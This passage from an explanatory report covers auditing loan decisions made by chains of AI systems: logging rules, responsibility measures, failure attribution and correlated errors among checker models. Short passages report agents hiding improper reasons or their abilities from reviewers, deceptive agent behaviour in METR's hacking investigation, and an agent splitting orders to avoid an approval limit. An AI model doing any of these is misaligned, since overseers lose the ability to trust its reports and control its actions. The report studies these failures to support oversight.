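| Later changes | 24 March, after a complaint: income corrected to $4,333, ratio to 21%, loan approved | Whether the lender fixed the mistake and kept the original entries |

Each item helps distinguish between explanations. If the agent had looked up an old policy with a lower ceiling, the fault would lie in the lender's document library. In Solozobov's example from fraud detection, a payment with a risk score of 0.72 passes because only payments scoring 0.75 or more go to review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs both numbers and the reason for the threshold to judge whether the model or the threshold was at fault.

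Suppose the record doesn't include the document model's version. The auditor can still see that the refusal was wrong by comparing the payslip with the extracted income, but can't tell whether a model update caused the misreading.

Say the lender tried version 4.2 on a random half of its files from March to June and kept version 4.1 for the rest. It refused 640 applicants under each version, and 26 of the 1,280 refusals resulted from a misread pay period. If the records include the version used for each file, the auditor might find that all 26 came from version 4.2, which would suggest that the update caused the error and that the lender should go back to 4.1. If the records omit the version, the auditor sees an error in 2% of refusals and can't rule out that both versions make it occasionally.

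If the lender had switched every file to the new version on the same day, the date of each decision and a log of updates would have been enough to identify the version used. They aren't enough when a supplier changes its model without telling anyone.

### What COSO recommends

For processes that use generative AI, COSO recommends storing prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores. The amount of detail should depend on how much explanation the control needs. In areas of significant impact, COSO also suggests an AI "bill of materials" that includes the system's standing instructions, parameters and any plugins, in enough detail for an investigation or audit. Organisations should document who approved each change to a prompt or threshold, and attach the reason for each override to the relevant transaction.

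The lender also needs a record of what reviewers do when they accept a draft. An article from the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what should make them intervene, and whom they can escalate a problem to, because an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in practice. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. For credit assessment, the vendor and the lender must decide for themselves whether, for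 instance, a log without the prompt would be enough.

Two technical standards, EN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually help, but neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The draft of EN 18229-1 covers the events that deployers need for monitoring, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is due in June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. That is less than six months before the logging duties start for credit assessment.

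Those duties apply from 2 December 2027. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore sell the same credit score for years without having to meet the logging requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

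Once the duties apply, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the same minimum for providers. Six months is short for an audit of decisions, because an auditor who starts in August might find January's logs gone, and a lender needs about a year to see who repaid. The lender may have to keep its logs longer, because financial institutions must store them with the records that financial law already requires.

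Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, according to a guide from the software vendor Flux Point Studios. An auditor reviewing a refusal three years later might find a description of how the system should have worked but no record of what it did with that applicant's file.

### Why records made at the time are stronger

Suppose the lender asks the underwriter in August why they signed the refusal in March. The underwriter now knows that the refusal was wrong, has signed thousands of other files since, and has a reason to remember checking the income. A log entry from 9 March showing that the underwriter did not open the payslip is not affected by any of this.

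Asking the agent to explain the refusal is no better, because it has no memory of drafting it and would write a new explanation from whatever is in the file. The supplier may also have replaced the underlying model since then. Solozobov therefore requires a good record to include evidence produced at the time of the decision.

A record made at the time can still be false. An underwriter can type "income checked" without checking, and someone can edit an entry later. Solozobov's scheme makes later edits detectable by numbering the records and linking them in a hash chain. Each record carries a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's code. If someone changes an entry, its code no longer matches its contents, and a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing. A person who controls the whole system could recalculate every code, so the lender should regularly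 give the latest code to someone outside, such as its auditor.

Even a complete and genuine record may not show that a decision was wrong. Rerunning the same models on the same inputs should usually produce the same refusal, which confirms how the refusal came about but not that it was right. Solozobov points out that a record shows what the system received, which may differ from what it should have received. If the lender had kept the extracted income of $2,000 a month but deleted the payslip, the record would look like that of a correct refusal unless the applicant complained.

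### Evidence held by suppliers

The lender can't keep evidence that only its suppliers hold. In a November 2026 analysis, also for the IAPP, Ana Jankov and Piernot explain that a company's software provider, its cloud provider, the developer of the underlying model and other suppliers may each hold part of the evidence about one decision. The company's own software often logs what it sends to an AI service and what comes back, but it often leaves out the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and any later processing of the answer.

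The lender's vendor knows which version of its model produced a credit score and which data went into it. The company that hosts the agent's language model knows when it last updated that model. The lender may have to explain a refusal that depended on both models, but the AI Act's retention rules only require each company to keep the logs under its own control, not to share them with the others.

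The lender can close some of the gap through its contracts. It could require the vendor to return a version number with every score and to keep the underlying data for as long as applicants can challenge a refusal. COSO suggests that organisations may need suppliers to notify them of changes, or may have to verify the changes independently. The lender could check for changes itself by sending the vendor the same 50 invented applications every week. If a score changes, the vendor has changed something. Because a language model's answers can vary by chance, the lender would have to submit each test file to the agent several times and compare how often it drafts "decline".

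### Can an auditor trust the reasons an AI gives?

The agent drafts a reason with every recommendation, and many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Either account may leave out what shaped the model's output, so neither is fully reliable as audit evidence.

If a lender rewards its agent for giving reasons that the compliance team likes, the agent might learn to leave out improper reasons while still acting on them.

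An auditor can test a stated reason by changing one detail in the file and running the agent again. Suppose the agent recommends declining an applicant, citing a short employment history and not the address. The auditor submits the file 20 times with the original address and 20 times with one in a wealthier area. If the agent drafts "decline" 19 times with the first address and 8 times with the second, the address mattered. This test needs the original inputs, prompt and model version, so a lender that kept only the stated reason couldn't run it.

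The lender should still keep the reasons, because they show what the underwriter read before signing and an auditor can check whether they are true. For example, "Debt too high relative to income" was false for the applicant whose payslip was misread, regardless of what produced that reason.

### Who reads all the records?

Detailed records can be far too long for people to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigators were two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. If every transcript were that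 length, reading them all would take more than 30 working years.

The investigators had six days on site, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors and expected that others remained.

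The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been deceptive. The model doing the reading was one of those involved in the incident. METR found no sign that it had lied, but was not confident it could tell. The investigators thought that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

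METR would have saved some effort if the transcripts had included the time of each action. Instead, it had to estimate the times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Hall and Thompson (2026; not the Thompson who wrote about many hands), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI models detect misbehaviour in such logs. They used logs of AI agents at work, which human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms allowed on 5% of the logs without misbehaviour, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases where an agent hid its abilities. Two other models refused to do the work.

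At those rates, most of the lender's flagged records would be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decision records contain a serious mistake. An AI reader that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 records with serious mistakes and 495 without. Staff would have to check 575 records, only 14% of which contain a serious mistake, and the AI would miss the other 20 mistakes.

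Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are better for estimating how common a problem is than for catching every case. If q is the share of records that the AI flags, s the share of real mistakes it catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of records with mistakes is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 5.75%, so p = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, which is correct. But when mistakes are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false alarm rate were actually 5.5% and the auditor still assumed 5%, the estimate would rise to about 1.7%. A catch rate measured on logs of misbehaving agents also may not apply to misread payslips, so the auditor would need to measure both rates on the lender's own files.

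Loan files are much shorter than METR's transcripts, so people can read a random sample of 300. This gives a more trustworthy error rate than an AI reader with unknown faults would. The AI can then search the remaining files for mistakes like the ones the people found.

### How much should the lender keep?

Full records contain payslips, bank statements and sometimes details of an illness or divorce. Keeping them for years increases the amount of data that thieves could steal or staff could misuse, and the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Underwriters have privacy interests too, because a log of every document they open can also be used to monitor their work.

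Storing the records is a small part of the cost. At five megabytes per application, 12,000 applications a year would take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Connecting systems that log information in different ways, negotiating with suppliers and having people read the results all cost more. COSO describes the goal of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork", and advises keeping it in proportion to how significant the use is.

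Solozobov suggests three levels of record: a light one with only the required fields, a middle one with a shortened account of the context and logic, and a full one. The lender must choose the level before it knows which decisions people will challenge. It could keep full records for all refusals and overrides, where a mistake is most likely to harm an applicant or reveal a weak reviewer, and for a random tenth of the other approvals. Without that sample, an auditor would struggle to find out why the lender had approved loans it should have refused.

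The lender can reduce the privacy risk by storing personal documents separately from the rest of the record, limiting who can open them and logging each access. It could also delete the payslip early and keep only a code calculated from the file. The lender could use the code to confirm that a payslip produced later was the same one, but the applicant might no longer have a copy. It is safer to keep the payslip until the deadline for challenging the refusal has passed.

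## When several AI systems contributed, can an error be traced to one of them?

The simplest way to trace an error is the "but for" test. The auditor asks whether the decision would have been right if one component had behaved correctly. With the true income, the applicant with the misread payslip would have had a debt ratio of 21% and the lender would have approved the loan, so the auditor attributes the error to the document model.

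The test can identify more than one cause, because the lender would also have approved the loan if the underwriter had opened the payslip. A more awkward problem is that it sometimes identifies none.

### Two faults, each enough on its own

Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a credit score below 600. A second applicant has the same income, debts and fortnightly payslip as the first, so the document model again produces a debt ratio of 45%. This time the vendor also supplies a credit score of 580, which would be 660 if it reflected an old debt the applicant has since paid off.

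The lender still refuses if the auditor corrects the income alone, because of the score, or the score alone, because of the debt ratio. The test therefore identifies neither component as the cause, and each supplier could truthfully say that its mistake made no difference.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this problem by allowing for degrees. Their example is a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as:

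1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, and each of the winner's supporters in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1. For the second applicant, correcting either the score or the income would make the other decisive, so k is 1 and each fault has a degree of 1/2.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives the same answer by a different method. The auditor starts with a fault-free chain, adds the faults one at a time, and credits each fault with the change it makes. If the misreading comes first, it turns an approval into a refusal and gets 1. The stale score then changes nothing and gets 0. In the other order, the stale score gets 1 and the misreading gets 0. Each fault's average over the two orders is 1/2.

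### Two faults, both needed

Now suppose the lender is more lenient and refuses only applicants who fail both the debt ceiling and the score cut-off. Correcting either fault alone would have got the second applicant the loan, so k is 0 and each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever fault is added first changes nothing and the one added second causes the refusal, so each still averages 1/2.

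| | Either fault is enough | Both faults are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Blames neither | Blames both |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| What would have prevented the refusal | Correcting both | Correcting either one |

The degree of responsibility shows how close a single correction would have come to preventing the refusal, and the degrees don't have to add up to 1. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so it is better for dividing a payment, such as compensation for the applicant. But it assigns half to each component whether preventing the refusal required fixing both or either one. An auditor who reports only that the vendor was "50% responsible" leaves out what the lender most needs to know, which is whether one correction would have been enough. It would be better to report the result of each combination of corrections,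 and to add a share of responsibility only if someone needs one.

Shapley shares also depend on how the auditor divides the chain. Suppose the agent should have compared the income with the bank statements, which would have exposed the misreading. Under the lenient policy, the refusal then needed three faults, and each gets 1/3. The vendor's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although its score was just as stale. The auditor should therefore settle the list of components before calculating shares.

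The order of events can also matter. Under the strict policy, the agent might check the debt ratio first and draft "decline" without looking at the score. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Billy's is 0. By the same reasoning, the misreading would get 1/2 and the stale score 0. A Shapley calculation based only on the final decision would still give them 1/2 each, so the auditor has to check the log to see whether the agent used the score.

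### Finding the fault in a log

These calculations assume that the auditor knows which components were faulty. That can be hard to establish when a team of language-model agents exchanges dozens of messages before reaching an answer, so researchers have tested whether another AI model can find the fault by reading the log of a failed task.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran the first major test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The experts used a version of the but-for test: they looked for an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

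Models at the time did badly. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Its best accuracy at finding the step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. Random guessing would have been right about 12% of the time.

Results on the same dataset have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (2026) identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. Its use of a newer model explains only part of the improvement, because that model found the right step between 18% and 32% of the time with the three simple methods from 2025. DeFA has the model first map which steps relied on which earlier ones, then trace how each suspected error spread. In logs of 33 to 130 steps, however, it found the right step only 17.2% of the time.

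Other methods score much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to rank the steps of a log by their wording. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model's internal signals instead. *BLADE* (2026) examines how each step used the information it received. The table shows the share of faulty steps each method found, though the methods did not all use the same logs.

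| Method | Natural failures | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| *DeFA* | 53% | 80% |
| *BLADE* | 31% and 54% on two sets | 57% to 81% on three sets |
| Jin and colleagues | 27% to 45% on four sets | 91% |
| Duan and colleagues | 27% | 91% |

Length explains some of the gap. Duan and colleagues' logs with planted errors average about six steps, compared with about 27 for the natural failures on which their method scored 27%. But planted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a popular set of planted errors and found that in one agent system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. Picking the last step with reasoning would have identified the faulty step in 310 of 311 logs, without reading any of the text. Models trained on these logs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99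 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

In one set of naturally occurring customer-service failures, always blaming the last step was right 96% of the time, and no trained method did better, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

An auditor who wants to use such a tool should therefore test it on the lender's own wrong refusals, using cases where people have already established the cause. If the document model caused 80% of those, a tool that is right 75% of the time is less accurate than always blaming the document model.

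Most of these tests also look for a single decisive error. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that in practice small errors may build up into large ones, and *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures often contain several related errors. A tool that identifies only one error would not fully explain why the second applicant was refused, even if it spotted the misread payslip.

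BLADE's approach may be the most useful for the lender, because an auditor can apply it by hand. The auditor compares each component's output with its input to separate steps that introduce an error from steps that pass one on. The document model introduced an error by recording fortnightly pay as monthly income, and the agent passed it on when it correctly calculated the ratio from that income. The auditor would check the vendor's score against the applicant's credit history as it stood on the day of the decision. A lender's chain is short enough for this to be practical, at least for a sample of refusals.

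### Replaying the chain

When a log suggests what caused an error, the auditor can test that explanation by replaying the chain of systems. The auditor restores the chain to its state just before the suspected error, puts in the correct value, reruns the later steps, and checks whether the decision changes. One rerun is enough if every later step follows fixed rules. If a language model is involved, the auditor needs several reruns because the model's output can vary.

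Suppose the auditor reruns the agent 20 times on the second applicant's file under the strict policy, with each combination of corrections:

| What the auditor corrects | "Decline" drafts in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| The income | 19 |
| The score | 20 |
| Both | 1 |

Correcting one fault at a time would have made both look unimportant, though together they raised the chance of a "decline" from 5% to 100%. The Shapley calculation averages how much each fault raises that chance across the two orders in which the faults can be added. The misreading raises it by 95 points when added first and 5 when added second, for an average of 50. The stale score raises it by 90 and 0, for an average of 45. The gap between these averages comes from a single draft, so it could easily be chance. Testing four possibly faulty components would take 320 reruns across 16 combinations.

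The first row of the table is a control, and leaving it out can lead an auditor to credit a correction with successes that would have happened anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failures by AI agents handling tasks such as refunds and product recalls in a simulated retailer's back office. When they restarted the runs at random points without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

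Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to diagnose each failure and propose one replacement action. They then let the original agent continue from that point five times with the replacement, and compared its success rate with its rate when it repeated its original action. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models could have been due to chance. There were five failures that no model could repair.

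Small differences in diagnosis could greatly affect whether the agent succeeded. In one case, nine models each rewrote an email at step 43, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five without the change. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent's successes fell from three in five to none.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the auditor has found where the error began. Making the agent check the bank statements would have prevented the first applicant's refusal, but the document model would still have misread the payslip. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit, saying that their score measures whether a correction works and that the corrected step may not be the earliest cause.

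### When outputs vary or a model has changed

A few reruns can rule out very little. If three reruns all end in approval, the true chance of refusal could still be as high as 63%, because three approvals in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³). *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports this problem for 1,184 steps of its agents' runs, where so few reruns could rule out only differences larger than 63 percentage points. After 20 approvals in a row, the chance of refusal could still be as high as 14%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 approvals in a row.

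Rerunning too much of the chain can also make an irrelevant step look decisive. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, built a four-step chain in which two steps had no influence on the result. Rerunning an irrelevant step and everything after it changed the result as much on average as rerunning the decisive step, because the decisive step came later and was rerun too. To avoid this, the lender's auditor should keep the recorded output of every component that doesn't depend on the corrected one. To test the income figure, for example, the auditor should rerun the agent but keep the vendor's score at 580.

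Even careful replays can trace an error to different components, depending on the rule for choosing between them. The rule in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) picks the last step at which a fresh attempt could still change the outcome. Mahale's alternative picks the step whose own action made the most difference. On Mahale's chain, the two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule always picked the step that carried out the decision, and Mahale's usually picked the step that had supplied it with information. At the lender, these might be the agent and the document model. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so an auditor should choose the rule in advance and state it in the report.

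Turning off a model's deliberate randomness may not make a replay exact. Mahale cites an experiment in which a language model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt at its least random setting, produced 80 different answers because of how the server handled varying numbers of requests at once. Changing the hardware or software can also alter the output. Shah found that a model replayed exactly when it ran locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed. A lender that rents its language model from a supplier usually can't control these conditions.

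If the supplier has replaced the model, the auditor can no longer rerun the original chain. Rerunning the uncorrected file on the new model would at least show how much its output differs from the original. If the old agent drafted "decline" and the new one drafts "approve" from the same wrong income, the auditor can learn little from the new model about why the old one declined. The auditor may still be able to recalculate the parts that follow fixed rules, such as the debt ratio, if the lender kept the inputs and the policy in force that day.

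The stale score is harder, because only the vendor can work out what it should have been. If the vendor has retired version 7.1 of its model, a new score from version 7.2 would reflect both the updated credit history and the updated model. The vendor could isolate the effect of the history by scoring the old and new histories with version 7.2, but the auditor would then have to assume that the old debt changed version 7.1's score by about as much.

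### Why a causal share does not show who should answer

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure of responsibility. They define blame separately, based on what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

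At the lender, a manager decided to use extracted incomes without checking them. If the manager had good reason to believe the document model misread one payslip in 100, their degree of blame for any one applicant's refusal would be at most 0.01. If complaints had already shown that the model misread nearly every fortnightly payslip, their degree of blame for the refusal of an applicant paid fortnightly would be close to 1. The model's causal share in the refusal is the same in both cases.

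The person who should answer for an error may also work outside the company that supplied the faulty component. If the lender chose monthly score updates because daily ones cost more, the stale score resulted from the lender's decision. Someone could also be answerable for a check that nobody built, but the calculation won't include that check unless the auditor lists it as a component.

The lender made the decision, so its decision owner has to explain the whole refusal to the applicant, whatever the shares. How the lender and the vendor divide the compensation depends on their contract and the law, so a share of 1/2 does not mean that the vendor owes half. If the contract allows scores up to 30 days old and this one was 20 days old, the vendor may owe nothing.

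## Can a set of interacting AI systems be assured?

Fixing the component behind one bad refusal doesn't tell the lender how often its whole chain goes wrong, and neither does testing each component separately. Suppose the lender adds a fraud model, so that four AI systems contribute to each decision. Each system is wrong in 2% of files, and any one error spoils the decision. If the errors are independent, the share of bad decisions is:

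1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The share of bad decisions is 2% if all four systems fail on the same files and 8% if no two fail on the same file. With 12,000 applications a year, the same four test results could therefore mean 240 bad decisions or 960.

Even 960 is not a true maximum, because a decision can go wrong when every component passes its own test. The document model might correctly record "pay: $2,000" from a fortnightly payslip, and the agent might correctly apply the debt ceiling to an income of $2,000 a month. The error arises between the two components, because the record omits the pay period and the agent treats the figure as monthly.

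### Checkers with the same blind spots

The lender could have a second model check the document model's work. If the document model is wrong in 2% of files and the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of files still contain an undetected error, or 24 a year. If the checker fails on the same kinds of file as the document model and misses 60% of the errors, that rises to 1.2%, or 144 a year.

Adding checkers may not help. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss only 1%, but if they always miss the same 10%, the second adds nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends testing a checker on errors actually made by the component it checks, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching those.

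Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%.

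Real models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

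A model is especially poor at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked six models to judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without saying which model had produced them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

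Using a checker from another company may help less than people expect. When Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal signals to judge statements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But these mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

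*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from adding a different model. One review by the model that wrote a document and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

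Some evidence also suggests that strong models make different errors from one another. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked work against detailed requirements, and their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some models were stricter than others, which may explain why their errors overlapped less than on multiple-choice tests, where every model can choose the same plausible wrong answer.

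COSO suggests cross-checking outputs "across independent models", but two models with different names may not be independent. To check, the lender can collect the errors that people found in re-performed files and count how many the checking model misses. It could also use a test from Gorbett and colleagues that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The test asks both models about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "this applicant earns more than $3,000 a month" and "this applicant earns $3,000 a month or less". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both misread the payslip, they will consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and the test won't detect the error.

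### How interactions go wrong

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. They illustrate a cascading error with a hypothetical manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books the trucks. The last three agents do their jobs properly with the number they receive, but each makes the mistake more expensive.

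In a feedback loop, a system's output comes back as its input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later research, fast trading algorithms contributed to the crash by reacting to the disturbance, though they did not start it. A slower loop could form at the lender. If the vendor lowers people's scores when they make many loan applications, a mistaken refusal could send someone to other lenders, lower their score and cause the next refusal.

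Components can also have conflicting objectives. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, one agent at a retailer tries to keep products in stock while another tries to reduce the money tied up in unsold goods. The second agent requires approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts.

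Even identical agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two resources without seeing the others' choices. After learning that a job had succeeded at the first, all nine chose it. They completed six jobs and left the second resource idle, whereas a coordinated split would have completed eight.

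Some interactions cross company boundaries. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had chosen at random. Good recruiters would also agree about some weak applicants, so not all of these rejections are mistakes. But if many lenders use the same vendor's score, one error can prevent a person from getting credit anywhere, and an auditor who examines a single lender won't see it.

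### When no agent looks after the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In the main task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

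The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% required treating at least 27. That would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents were told both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

In each run, either a single agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

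In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An auditor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same kind of team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished system on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Single agents had an average advantage of 24 points across all five models. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced that advantage to 4 points, which could have been chance.

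A weakness of that analysis is that the researchers used another AI model to label the behaviours and gave it each run's result beforehand. The model had to support every label with a quotation, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for neglect in the bad runs. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The researchers also tried several remedies:

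| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Partly closed the gap for two models |
| Agents or the manager review the work, with or without safety instructions | No reliable improvement |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One agent becomes safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part | Worked well for three of the five models |
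| Safety lead and specification together | Brought teams back to the level of single agents |

The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though one model's teams remained 8 points behind. The safety lead's role is similar to a decision owner's. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, so the remedy may not transfer to other models. A lower safety score isn't necessarily an error, because the teams' software was cheaper to run and nobody had told the agents which goal came first. Before the lender asks an agent to balance speed against care in its decisions, it should say which matters more.

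### One agent for each user

Agents may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team of agents, with one for each user. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The lender would create a similar situation if it gave each applicant an agent and all the agents drew on one monthly lending limit.

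The table shows results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, when the agents in a team could communicate.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for software changes | Value released in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
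| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% and 74% | 71% and 65% |

In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. Among those patients, in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts that made the case urgent. In the group orders, the request had nearly always gone to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before reading it.

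Each failure needed its own remedy. A lead agent helped the teams that shared a computing budget. But giving one agent sole control of the checkout barely helped with group orders. With that change, 47% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions lifted Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent. A team therefore need not do worse than a single agent, but the lender would have to test any remedy on its own chain.

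### Contracts between components

A component contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The lender's might begin like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Document model | A legible payslip in a supported format | Income per month and the pay period it used, or a warning that it found no pay period |
| Credit score | A credit history no more than 30 days old | A score, its date and the model version |
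| Agent | A monthly income and a dated score | A draft that follows the current credit policy |

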